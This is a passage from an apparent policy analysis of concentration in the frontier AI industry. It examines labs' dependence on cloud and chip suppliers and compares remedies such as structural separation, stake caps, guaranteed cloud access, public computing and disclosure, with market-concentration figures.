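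Some chips would still go untracked. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about 2.6 times what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Those chips probably belong to many buyers, which makes them harder to use for one large model. But an agreement that relied only on official sales records could miss enough chips to supply a frontier lab.

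A supplier can also stop a lab whose leaders misuse its models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, so an outside company could switch many of them off. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' machines, so nobody outside has the same power over them. Owning its computers can protect a lab from a hostile supplier, but it can also remove a check on the lab's leaders.

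This check depends on the supplier's information and motives. A cloud company can measure a lab's use of chips and electricity without knowing what the lab's models are doing. It also earns money from the lab, so it may hesitate to cut off a large customer on a suspicion.

So far, labs that share suppliers make many important decisions themselves. Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed to a restricted release, while Anthropic at first refused to withdraw its model. These different responses suggest that the labs' shared suppliers weren't dictating safety policy.

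More rivalry isn't always safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that a race for customers can push labs to skimp on testing. Labs could reduce the risk by testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computers for safety work or agreeing to pause at certain danger levels. Fear of antitrust cases may discourage them, because an agreement to pause can look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead proposes clearer official guidance and legal protection for such cooperation. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would have no competitors pressing it to cut corners, but doubts that this would justify the danger of giving one group so much power.

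### Comparing remedies

Most proposed remedies would change one or two of the measurements and leave the rest as they are.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split clouds from labs | suppliers' control of labs, MHHI delta | dependence on TSMC and memory makers | labs lose their parents' computers and money |
| Limit suppliers' stakes | financial interests, MHHI delta | supplier overlap | labs have less capital |
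| Guarantee access to clouds | computing lost when a supplier refuses | accidents and shortages | officials have to ration scarce machines |
| Public computing | cloud shares, time to replace a supplier | dependence on the same chip factories | billions of dollars a year |
| Disclose ties | missing entries in the tables | the ties themselves | rivals learn one another's plans |

Vaithyanathan lists proposals to bar cloud companies from developing their own foundation models. Among the five labs, such a ban would affect Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If Google sold DeepMind, Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic would add nothing to the modified index, where it now adds 69 points, and Google would have less reason to favour one lab over another.

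But DeepMind would then need to rent about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, probably from Google, so more labs would depend on outside clouds. If Google and SpaceX closed their labs instead of selling them, the remedy would increase concentration, raising the HHI from 2,219 for all five labs to about 3,530 for the remaining three.

Another proposal would prevent chip designers from investing in AI developers. A looser version could cap any supplier's stake. With a 5 percent cap, Google's stake in Anthropic would add 25 points to the index instead of 69. But the cap would restrict a major source of funding. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's 2026 funding round, and suppliers bought all $26 billion of the shares in Anthropic's private sale. A cap would also do little about the danger that a supplier cuts off a lab, because it wouldn't give any lab a second source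 of computers.

Guaranteed access addresses that danger more directly. Some proposals would extend the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets advance rules for very large platforms, to cloud computing and foundation models. Regulators could require long notice before a cloud company ends a contract, or forbid the company from giving its own lab better terms. A notice period would be fairly easy to enforce. Equal treatment is harder to enforce during a shortage, when someone has to decide which lab waits. An equal-terms rule can also help a monopolist keep its prices high.

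Public computing would add a supplier that has no lab of its own. To match 5 percent of the five labs' computing at the end of 2025, a government would need about 306,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill works out to more than $9,300 for each H100-equivalent in its year-end fleet, so renting that many would cost at least $2.8 billion a year at similar prices. If the labs' computing quadrupled again in the next year, the same machines would equal just over 1 percent of it. Public computing on this scale could be useful for universities and small developers, but it wouldn't replace a cloud that a frontier lab had lost.

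A public data centre would also give its government more power over whoever used it. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would spread that power among more governments. But the June order applied to Anthropic's users anywhere in the world, so an American lab would have had to obey it even if its computers were in Europe. A foreign data centre offers more independence if a company outside US jurisdiction runs both the computers and the model.

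Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and would improve every measurement, though it wouldn't weaken the ties between labs, suppliers and investors. Cen and colleagues found that fragmented public records seriously limited their map of the industry. Companies could report their largest suppliers, any right to block a lab's decisions and how much notice each side must give. They could send the most sensitive terms to regulators in confidence to reduce the risk that rivals use them to coordinate.

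Officials would also have to disclose more for the scenarios that involve governments. 80,000 Hours recommends contracts that prevent any one person or office from gaining too much influence over AI, access for Congress and independent auditors to the most powerful systems, and tests for secret loyalties. It also warns that closer government oversight of labs can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Publishing the rules for releasing models, including who counts as a trusted partner, would at least let courts and legislators see how officials are using that oversight.
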